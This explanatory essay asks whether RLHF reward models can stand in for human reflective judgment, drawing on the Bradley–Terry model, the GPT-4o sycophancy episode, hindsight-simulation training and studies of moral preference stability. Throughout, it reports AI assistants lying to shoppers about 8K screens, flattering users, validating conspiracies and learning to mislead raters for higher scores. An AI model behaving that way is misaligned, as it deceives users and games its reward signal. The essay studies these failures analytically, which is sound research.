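# Whether Learned Reward Models Can Stand In for Human Reflective Judgment

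## Reward models, value specification and considered judgment

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs, with higher scores for those people are more likely to prefer. Developers use these scores in training in place of a person's verdict. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT and remains one part of how companies train language models. Developers usually fit the reward model to people's quick choices between two texts. But people also evaluate slowly, checking facts, hearing objections, and sometimes rejecting what they first liked. It is an open question whether a learned score can replace that slower process too.

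In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model as a shopping assistant, using satisfaction ratings from the end of each conversation. When a customer needs 8K screen resolution, the assistant answers that two of the three products on offer have it, but neither of those two does. The customers in this training were also simulated by a language model, but it is a familiar situation for advice to seem good in the shop and prove bad once the customer uses the product.

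Unlike that case, others have no specification sheet to settle them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude and found that some people had sent personal messages drafted by the assistant and then regretted it, with phrases like "it wasn't me". (Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe potential for this sort of harm.) A regretted message may contain nothing false, but the sender disowns it because it doesn't fit the person they take themselves to be.

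### From choices to a score

Value specification is the task of giving an AI system a usable statement of what people value, or a function that represents it. Writing that function by hand tends to go badly. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise the game's score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF to problems like this, where the goal is hard to specify, and explains the intuition behind the method as people finding it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

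*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers that GPT-3 was trained to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, for a training set of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model was itself a language model, with its last layer removed and a single number as its output.

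The Bradley–Terry model connects the choices to the numbers. It assumes that every output has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks A over B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. Write each strength as the exponential of a score r, and that share becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Add 5 to every score and no prediction changes, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. To fit the function, developers take each comparison in the data and compute a loss,

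loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

and then adjust the model's parameters to make the average loss smaller.

In the earlier example of the 8K customer, reply A wrongly promises 8K and reply B admits that no product has it. Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4 (invented numbers). The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.37 and training pushes the scores slightly further apart. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.17 and training pushes the scores closer together, a little more than twice as strongly.

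With many raters, the model fits best when its predicted probabilities match how often raters choose each option. If 69 raters in 100 choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 0.8. If the same 100 people read the specifications first and only 10 still choose A, the best-fitting gap becomes the logarithm of 10/90, about −2.2. The ranking flips even though the formula and the loss are unchanged. Whether a reward model tracks reflection therefore depends on what the raters did before they chose, which the mathematics does not constrain.

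In the last stage the language model practises against the score. Ouyang and colleagues gave it about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, scored its answers with the reward model, and adjusted it to make high-scoring answers more likely. For a prompt x and an output y, the quantity to maximise is, on average,

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that output, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that it gave before this stage began. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting point (its average is the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence), and β sets how heavy the penalty is. Ouyang and colleagues included it to limit overoptimisation, in which the score goes on rising while the thing it stands for gets worse.

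Even with the penalty, training amplifies the raters' leanings. A model that maximises this objective exactly multiplies its starting odds of giving A rather than B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). With a reward gap of 0.8 and a β of 0.2, that factor is about 55. A model that began by giving the two replies equally often would then give the false one 98% of the time, because a 69% majority of raters preferred it.

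The method worked in the sense its developers intended, since contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to any broader notion of "human values". RLHF has since become one of several components of training, according to Lambert, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. AI models also now supply many of the comparisons that people used to make.

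### Why anyone wants a substitute

The obvious reason to use a reward model in place of human judgment is cost. Ouyang and colleagues call it "prohibitively expensive" to have people supervise a model on every task it performs. Lambert estimates that a single human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent. Those prices are for quick choices. If a considered judgment took an hour, a million of them would take about 500 working years. Repeated judgments from the same person also wouldn't give clean data, because thinking hard about one case somewhat changes how that person thinks about the next.

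Speed is the other reason. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, give the examples of a fraud detector that goes through thousands of records a second and a car that abruptly asks its driver to take over. Nobody reflects well under those conditions. Yet they think that handing the reflection to the AI is "even more problematic", since it may lack the ability to interpret moral values in context. Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, so that argument is weaker than it was. Jonker et al. propose that the machine gather information and flag anomalies while people keep the final say. That helps with a few hard decisions a day, but not much with training, where every output needs a score.

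### What reflection involves

For reward models, considered judgment means what a person concludes after reflection. The best-known account of such reflection comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "considered judgments" more narrowly, for the judgments that reflection starts from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people make these judgments when they have the ability to decide rightly (they are reasonably well informed), the opportunity (they are not scared or upset) and the desire (they do not stand to gain or lose by the answer). The person then looks for general principles that would account for those judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises one or the other, going back and forth until the principles and judgments agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

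When a principle conflicts with a considered judgment, either can give way. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, takes an example from Rawls in which the principle gives way. Majority rule seems just in itself, but it conflicts with the conviction that no majority may override freedom of conscience. A judgment can give way when, for instance, research on framing effects suggests that someone holds it only because of how the question was put.

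In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that match their initial judgments and smooths out a few irregularities. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, which Rawls endorsed, they may revise anything in light of rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the pure form of the wide version "an impossibly demanding method". A Harvard course handout adds that the method does not assume that anyone will reach a final equilibrium or that there is only one. This complicates the use of a reward model, because there may be no single conclusion for it to predict.

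On this account, reward-model training resembles the narrow kind at best. Training adjusts the function to fit the raters' choices, but nobody asks a rater to reconsider a choice that looks odd given the fitted function. Brophy similarly complains that in training on a written "constitution", where an AI model critiques answers using a list of principles, the principles are used to correct the answers but are not revised in response to them. This seems right within a single training run, but it is too harsh over several years because Anthropic has updated the constitution it uses for Claude, as Lambert notes.

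The contractors met only some of Rawls's entry conditions. They had no personal stake in the answers, but they could not know where an answer would be used, and Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking them whether outputs were potentially harmful because the question required too much speculation.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt approached reflection through desires. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a first-order desire as a desire to do a certain thing, and a second-order desire as a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. Lecture notes from MIT retell Frankfurt's example of two drug addicts. One wants not to want the drug, but the craving is too strong. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", has no preference about which desire moves them to act.

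Both addicts take the drug, so a reward model fitted to what they take would score the drug equally high for both. They differ in reflective endorsement, which is a person's approval, on reflection, of what they value or how they came to value it. The people who disowned their messages seem closer to the unwilling addict, because they had wanted something to send but did not want to be someone who sends that kind of message. Developers could capture some of this difference by asking raters another question, such as which of two replies they would want themselves to prefer. The Bradley–Terry formula could be fitted to those answers too.

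### What the score could aim at

"Value" in "value specification" can mean several things. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Ouyang and colleagues cite, distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the 8K customer.

| Target | The system does | With the 8K customer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person literally asks for | finds the cheapest listing with "8K" in it, which is a cable |
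| Expressed intentions | what the person means by the request | finds a working 8K screen |
| Revealed preferences | what the person's behaviour shows they prefer | offers the large discounted screens this customer usually buys |
| Informed preferences | what the person would want if rational and informed | offers a 4K screen, if the customer would switch on learning what 8K adds and costs |
| Interest or well-being | what is objectively good for the person | advises against buying, if the customer is deep in debt |
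| Values | what it morally ought to do, by an individual's or a society's standards | also counts the effects on other people |

Comparison data is closest to revealed preferences, though contractors choose on behalf of strangers. The list does not include considered judgment by name. Informed preferences are close to it, but they are hypothetical. They describe what someone *would* want, and so belong with idealised judgment, meaning what a person would conclude after more or better reflection than has taken place. They are also narrower than considered judgment, because reflection of Rawls's kind can change a person's ends, while someone fully informed and perfectly logical can still want something cruel.

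### Three meanings of "stand in for"

A claim that reward models can stand in for reflection may be a claim about prediction, about optimisation or about authority.

As a *prediction*, the claim is that the score agrees with what people conclude after reflection. Researchers can test this by collecting considered judgments on cases the model has not seen and counting how often the model gives the higher score to the output people endorsed.

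The claim that a reward model can stand in for reflective judgment can mean that the model is a *safe target*, so that when a system searches for high-scoring outputs, it finds ones that people would endorse on reflection. Good prediction does not guarantee this. For example, a score might be right for 99 outputs in 100 but rank the remaining one, which is bad, above everything else. A system that generates 100 outputs and keeps the top one will then pick a bad output about 63% of the time, and with 500 outputs it will do so more than 99% of the time. A safe target can also be a poor predictor. A score that rewards only the reply "check the specification sheet" would be a fairly safe target for a shopping assistant, but it would poorly predict what customers think of the assistant's advice.

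A prediction of someone's judgment can be accurate without having the authority of that judgment, just as an exit poll doesn't elect anyone, however accurate it is. When a woman thinks over whether to forgive her brother, her conclusion settles the matter partly because it is hers, in that she can give her reasons for it, answer for it and take it back. A correct forecast of her conclusion has none of those features. Frankfurt saw a related difference within a single person. In a passage quoted on a Pomona College course page, he writes that a person can feel unfree even when his will matches his second-order volitions, if he realises that the match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance".

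A fair objection is that people defer to doctors and lawyers all the time and are no worse for it. Sharma and colleagues accept this, counting deference as harmful only where it leads to distorted beliefs, inauthentic value judgments or actions at odds with the person's own values. But a patient has usually chosen the doctor and can get a second opinion. Someone could give a reward model authority on similar terms. A good record of predictions would be their reason for doing so, but they would still have to make that decision.

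## What raters approve of at once and what they judge later

Developers fit reward models to quick choices, which are a form of immediate approval (a rating or choice that someone gives during an interaction or just after it). Someone who rates the same answer differently a week later may have learned how following it turned out, changed their mind about what they wanted, or been undecided both times. A reward model that stands in for reflection would have to treat these cases differently.

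### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

The best-known result of rewarding immediate approval is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

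OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said that the update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The ratings were probably not the only cause. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that several training changes interacted badly and that ChatGPT's new memory feature made the effect stronger. OpenAI's explanation doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

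Quick approval also failed as a check on the result. OpenAI's usual evaluations and small user tests showed positive results and no warning signs, so the company went ahead. Some experts had raised concerns about the model's style of communication, but OpenAI had no test for excessive friendliness. This is a small piece of evidence, but the experts, whose job was to look closely, noticed something that ordinary test users did not.

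### Thumbs-up for Claude

The regretted messages come from a study of Claude conversations that also has more systematic evidence. Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are false, or their value judgments or actions don't fit their own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, a conversation's potential to cause any of these three problems. For example, a conversation has potential for distorted beliefs if the assistant confirms a user's belief in a government plot, for distorted value judgments if the user asks the assistant whether they are a good person, and for distorted actions if the user hands over all their personal decisions.

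Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from "none" to "severe", and more than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. The most common severe kind, potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. Potential for distorted beliefs usually came from sycophantic validation and much less often from invented facts.

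Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a second dataset of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. This was true for all three kinds of potential and consistent across topics.

It isn't clear why. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term preferences may conflict with people's longer-term interests, or that people may have a robust desire to defer. The smaller set of conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened offers a clue. Ratings were again above average when users had adopted a false belief, but far below average when they had acted or judged against their own values. The signs of this second kind of harm often included expressions of regret. So users seem to give lower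 ratings once they notice a distortion, but they wouldn't notice a false belief they had just adopted, because they think it is true.

Each thumb applies to a whole conversation, and the data contain no version of that conversation in which the assistant pushed back, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated one. They might have liked it even better. Many of the worst conversations also ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and someone who stays that long presumably likes the conversation already. It does seem safe to draw Sharma and colleagues' weaker conclusion that, if users found disempowerment potential obvious and unpleasant, the ratings ought to show it. They also cite more direct causal evidence from an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2025), in which talking to a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair real conflicts with others.

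Training can draw on more than raw thumbs ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 invent 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invites a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. From these they used best-of-N sampling, which takes N replies and keeps the one the preference model scores highest, and checked how often the chosen reply was disempowering as N grew.

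The preference model didn't share the raw thumbs ratings' tilt toward disempowering replies, but selecting for its scores barely changed how often such replies appeared. Whether that counts as a failure depends partly on the grading. If a user asked for a moral verdict, a direct answer counted as disempowering, while a reply that sent the question back to the user did not. The grader sometimes graded two replies with identical advice differently because one added something like "but you know best". A person who had thought it over might still prefer the direct answer in some of these cases, so a nearly unchanged rate is not clearly the wrong result.

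### Foresight and hindsight

A plausible reason why people approve of bad advice is that they are rating a prediction. Liang and colleagues, who trained the shopping assistant that lied about 8K screens, make this precise with two quantities. Let U be how well things actually go for the customer after the conversation. Then

foresight value = average of U over the outcomes the customer expects

hindsight value = average of U over the outcomes an independent model of the world predicts

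The foresight and hindsight values both use the customer's preferences, but the foresight value averages over the customer's beliefs about the world, while the hindsight value averages over the world model's. The customer's beliefs come partly from the conversation, so the assistant can raise the foresight value just by making the customer more optimistic. The world model predicts outcomes without seeing the conversation, so the assistant can raise the hindsight value only through what the customer goes on to do, for example by steering them to a product that meets their needs.

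In Liang and colleagues' scoring, the 8K customer gets 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so at most 1. Suppose the false reply leaves the customer 90% sure (an invented figure) that a certain TV has 8K and is the cheapest that does. Buying it then has a foresight value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. After the honest reply the customer buys nothing, which has a foresight value of 0, so a rater who goes by foresight prefers the false reply. A rater with hindsight knows that the TV lacks 8K, scores the false reply −1 and the honest one 0, and prefers the honest reply.

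Liang and colleagues built a training method on this, called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). A simulated customer talks to the assistant and makes a choice, and a language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the TV turns out to have 8K. A judge, also a language model, picks the better of two such experiences after seeing how each turned out. On a scale from −1 to 1, training the Llama-2-7B model on immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 and a true utility of −0.71. With hindsight, satisfaction fell to 0.41 but true utility rose to 0.18. The simulation doesn't have to be very good. True utility was still 0.12 when the researchers simulated outcomes with the small assistant model itself instead of one ten times larger.

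They also prove how far ahead hindsight needs to look. Suppose each later step counts γ times as much as the one before it, and rewards lie between a lowest value r_min and a highest value r_max. After N steps of hindsight, the comparison between two options can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps, which is too loose to be very useful, but it falls below 0.05 after 50 steps. A shopping trip ends quickly, but 50 steps might be a long time for career advice.

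All of that used simulated customers and judges. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, gave them a requirement such as 8K resolution, and had them shop with one of two assistants built on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the item.

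| Average result | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the worrying one for reward models, because anyone who collected only immediate ratings would have concluded that the two assistants were about equally good.

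The benefit also carried over to tasks outside shopping, though unevenly. On TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, hindsight training raised the average score on hallucination questions from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback lowered it slightly. The improvement in sycophancy was much smaller. The sycophancy score, which measures how far a model's answers shift when the user's stated preference changes, fell from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight training and rose to 0.700 with immediate feedback.

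### Second thoughts in everyday use

Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, studied people's own conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whereas participants in the shopping study had to pretend to want 8K resolution. They used a browser extension called BITE, which asks the user to rate a conversation when it falls under one of nine topics, such as travel or homework. The extension then monitors the user's Gmail and asks for a second rating if an email on the same topic, such as a booking confirmation, shares enough words with the conversation. Eight people used it for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 71 of which had both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

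When participants changed a rating, it was mostly for the worse. They lowered their rating in 32 of 40 changes to trust, 36 of 54 to relevance and 20 of 23 to accuracy. All 29 changes to clarity were downward, and all 15 changes to harmfulness were towards more harm.

With eight participants, the study does little more than show that the method works. Of the five dimensions, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one "significant" result about 23% of the time even if nothing had really changed. The result for clarity is also odd, because 29 independent ratings that all moved the same way would give a tiny p-value, but Gebreegziabher and colleagues report 0.068. The usual approximation gives that value for four people who all move in the same direction, which suggests that the test compared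 participants and that about half of them never changed their view of clarity. Most of the conversations (69%) were about homework, so the study also provides little evidence about relationships, where Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates.

The interviews are more informative than the statistics. One participant passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence, and one of them pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe, found parts of it confusing and had to get help from YouTube. A third discussed a school project, then read several papers and raised the scores for relevance and accuracy. Each participant learned something about the answer that they could hardly have known when they first read it.

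### Does hindsight examine values?

Most of these second thoughts correct a factual mistake, and RLHS training is limited to the same kind of correction. The customer's requirement is fixed at the start, and hindsight shows whether the TV met it. Nobody asks the customer whether 8K was worth wanting, and the formulas treat preferences as a constant that no outcome can change. In terms of Gabriel's list of targets, hindsight moves a reward model from revealed preferences towards informed ones. That is progress, since a great deal of bad advice is bad because it is false, but it falls short of considered judgment because the customer's goals stay the same.

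The difference shows up when bad means lead to a good outcome. Sharma and colleagues describe some conversations in which Claude scripted romantic messages word for word and gave advice on when to send them and on psychological manipulation. If such a message gets the sender a date, the sender will probably rate the advice even more highly in hindsight. To object to it, they would have to ask whether they want to win someone over in that way, and success gives them little reason to ask. Liang and colleagues' formula also includes only the user's utility, so it leaves out the recipient's view.

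Consequences sometimes lead people to examine themselves. The users who disowned their messages did so after sending them, and ratings collected at that point would have recorded something close to reflective endorsement, or the lack of it. But people are more likely to question their thinking after a disaster than after a success. One way around this is to ask everyone to reflect, whatever the outcome. A participant in the BITE study reported that the repeated survey questions had made her notice how affirming the assistant was, and she concluded that she "shouldn't take every feedback too high". The questions changed how she wanted to treat praise, even though nothing had gone wrong. Reflective dialogue, which some researchers want to build into training, relies on the same effect.

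### Asking the same moral question again

People's answers can also change when they have learned nothing new. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, based on features such as the years of life each would gain and how long each had waited. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions recurred, with the patients and features in a different order. In the larger of the two studies, which analyzed 52 people, participants gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on easy choices and 86% to 88% of the time on three contested ones. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to every repeated question.

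Participants don't seem to have changed their answers out of carelessness. On the contested questions, they took longer when they departed from their usual choice, in one case 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices to estimate how much priority they gave each patient. Answers were less stable when the two patients' estimated priorities were closer. Most of the changes look like what one would expect from people making a close decision.

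A Bradley–Terry model handles close calls well, because it gives evenly matched options nearly equal scores. But its fitted scores don't depend on the order of the answers. Suppose two people each give ten answers, five for A and five for B. The first goes back and forth from session to session. The second picks A in the first five sessions, thinks it over, and picks B from then on. The best-fitting score difference is zero for both, although the second person has reached a considered judgment in favour of B.

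Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version of the experiment to measure how much moral preferences change over time and how this affects AI models trained on them. The 404 participants they analysed, who had each completed at least three sessions, changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered most to them, in which case a reward model should follow the later answers, or getting tired, in which case the earlier answers are better. The data fit both explanations, so choices alone don't reveal who has changed their mind. Keswani and colleagues call this an apparent "fundamental limitation of choice-based preference learning", because a choice comes without the reason for it.

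The instability also makes people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a neural version of the Bradley–Terry model on each participant's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict random variation in people's answers. The rest might shrink if the model had access to people's reasons.

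An earlier interview study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), collected such reasons from 20 members of the public as they discussed kidney transplant decisions. Four of them changed their opinion about whether some feature of a patient mattered while they were explaining their reasoning. One had said that a patient's ability to work after the transplant should not count, but when faced with two particular patients, decided that it mattered as a sign of the quality of life the patient would have. This closely resembles the back-and-forth that Rawls described. Six of the 20 were unsure of their decisions, and some participants said that more information about the patients might change their minds.

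Four out of 20 is a rough figure, compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. The study also had no comparison group that answered without giving reasons, and it didn't check whether the new opinions lasted. When a researcher asks people "why?", they may think they have said something wrong. Still, the four changes came with an account of what changed and why. The repeated choices lacked this, and a rater's click would have recorded only which patient the rater picked.

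### When the quick rating is the better one

Developers still have reason to use quick ratings. People's answers to the easy kidney questions hardly ever changed. In the BITE study, participants did not change their accuracy rating in about two-thirds of the pairs. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said, in the passage Futurism quotes, that the thumbs signal is often useful and that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong".

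The shopping study suggests when quick ratings can be trusted. Immediate satisfaction correlated significantly with true utility among people who used the assistant trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005), but not among people who used the other assistant (p = 0.47). Although both groups answered the same question about the same products, developers had trained the second assistant to produce high immediate ratings, and after that the ratings gave little information about it. With more pressure to earn high ratings, models can learn to mislead their raters. Quick ratings may therefore be a fair guide to a system until it is trained on them, and a poor one afterwards.

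Later ratings have their own problems. One is outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out, even if it was a good decision at the time. If an assistant recommends a train that is nearly always punctual and it breaks down, the passenger may well blame the assistant. Such bad luck averages out over thousands of ratings, but rare disasters are harder to deal with. Suppose an assistant advises people to save money by skipping fire insurance, and one in a thousand has a fire within a year. If 100 of them then rate the advice, there is a 90% chance that none has had a fire, in which case the advice will look excellent to them. More raters would help only a little, because a pairwise choice records which option someone preferred and not how much was at stake. A careful person considering the advice beforehand would judge it more accurately than people rating it in hindsight.

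Rationalisation pushes ratings in one direction, so it doesn't average out. Someone who has acted on advice has a motive to keep believing it was good. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which users came to believe in conspiracies or similar distortions, with the assistant's encouragement, and appeared to act on them. Some lost money or damaged their relationships, but most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Rationalisation may not be the right explanation, but these users still approved after seeing consequences.

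Even an honest second rating can be hard to interpret. Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that they can't fully separate improved judgment from hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one could have predicted it. They also warn that people who know they are in a study may be more critical than usual. Their participants earned bonuses for regular check-ins and substantial written answers. Someone who has said they trust an answer could easily take being asked again two days later as a hint to reconsider.

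## What is lost when judgments become one score

Suppose the ratings are ideal, with raters who checked the facts and chose between pairs of outputs as they still would later. Developers can fit a single score to those choices and use it to rate millions of new outputs cheaply and consistently. The score reflects what the raters preferred on average, but it leaves out their reasons and doubts, how strongly they felt, who disagreed, and whether anyone thought two outputs couldn't be compared.

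*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open reward model trained on 160,800 pairs of replies that Anthropic had collected to make assistants helpful and harmless. Before this training, the model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, other things being equal. Afterwards, it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher. Training had moved the scores in the intended direction, but in 26% of the pairs the model still scored the reply the human had rejected higher than the one they had chosen.

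Some of those human choices were probably mistakes. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same replies. It agreed with the human in 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched the human's choice both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human both times. Fitting usefully smooths over careless choices, but it also smooths over unusual, well-considered views, because both leave the same kind of record.

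### Strength of feeling

Imagine that 51% of raters slightly prefer reply A, which is worth 1 to them, to reply B, which is worth 0.9. The other 49% strongly prefer B, which is worth 1 to them, while A is worth 0. If everyone always chooses the reply they prefer, A wins 51% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. But the average values are

A: 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 0 = 0.51

B: 0.51 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 1 = 0.949

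The scores differ by only about 0.04, so the damage depends on how hard developers train the model against them. If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, training with a drift penalty of β = 0.2 would lead it to give reply A 55% of the time. With β = 0.01, it would give reply A 98% of the time.

More raters wouldn't show which group cares more, because everyone would have clicked the same way if the 51% had felt strongly and the 49% mildly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

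It isn't obvious that developers should aim for the highest average value. The calculation assumes that a value of 1 means the same for everyone, and elections ignore strength of feeling by design, partly because anyone can claim to feel strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Counting everyone's preferences equally, however strong, may be fairer, but developers who use the standard loss adopt something like this rule without having considered the choice.

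The problem is smaller when raters are inconsistent, because A's supporters then sometimes choose B, which reveals how little they have at stake. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person chooses noisily, following their own Bradley–Terry model, in which every difference in value is multiplied by k, a measure of how decisive people are. At a k of 10, A's mild supporters pick it 73% of the time and B's supporters almost never do, so A wins only 37% of the comparisons and B gets the higher score. A gets the higher score only if k is above about 39.

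If reflection makes people choose more consistently, their choices will contain less information about how much they care. Developers who hope to collect considered judgments would have to ask about that separately.

Noise doesn't solve the problem in general, either. Gölz and colleagues define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

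(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

however many people take part. At a k of 10, this is about 5. To see why, suppose that about 5% of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 95% value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The special option has five times the average value of any other. But with the right group sizes, every option wins exactly half of its comparisons, so nobody could pick out the special one from the data.

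RLHF can do much worse than this limit. When no set of scores fits all the choices, the fit is least accurate for the pairs that raters compared least often. The constraint on drifting from the starting model can then narrow the choice to two outputs that were rarely compared, and in the worst case the distortion grows exponentially with k. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It drops the single score and uses the win rates directly, looking for a mix of outputs that no rival mix beats more than half the time. These are worst-case results, and the distortion may be much lower with ordinary training data.

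### Who disagreed

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In their example, the hidden context is the rater's income. A company trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very bad for the students who need the money.

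They prove that, with hidden context, a fitted score ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an option wins against the others. The proof assumes that the score can take any shape and that raters see all pairs equally often. With two options, this ranking matches a majority vote. With three, it can differ from one. The earlier example shows this if we add a reply C that everyone likes less than B, so that the 51% rank the replies A, B, C and the 49% rank them B, C, A.

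| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

B now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other option head-to-head, as A does here. B does have the higher average value, but it wins only because developers happened to include C. Raters could also manipulate the outcome. If the 51% pretended to like C more than B, B's average would fall to 49% and A would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives raters this incentive to misreport.

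Some hidden context is fairly harmless. If it adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every option, as a rater's passing mood might, the fitted score generally still ranks options by average value. The score may not do so when hidden context affects some options much more than others, as income does with the Pell Grant.

Whether a rater reflected is hidden context too. If developers in the earlier 8K example pool three quick ratings for every careful one, raters prefer the false reply in 54% of comparisons, even though careful raters mostly reject it. Developers could easily avoid this by recording how each rater reached the choice and giving the reward model that information.

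For cases where nobody recorded the context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each output a range of possible scores, with probabilities, instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labeling which was which. In one version, the text accounted for 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, against 89% on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone, a sign that the combined data lacked some context.

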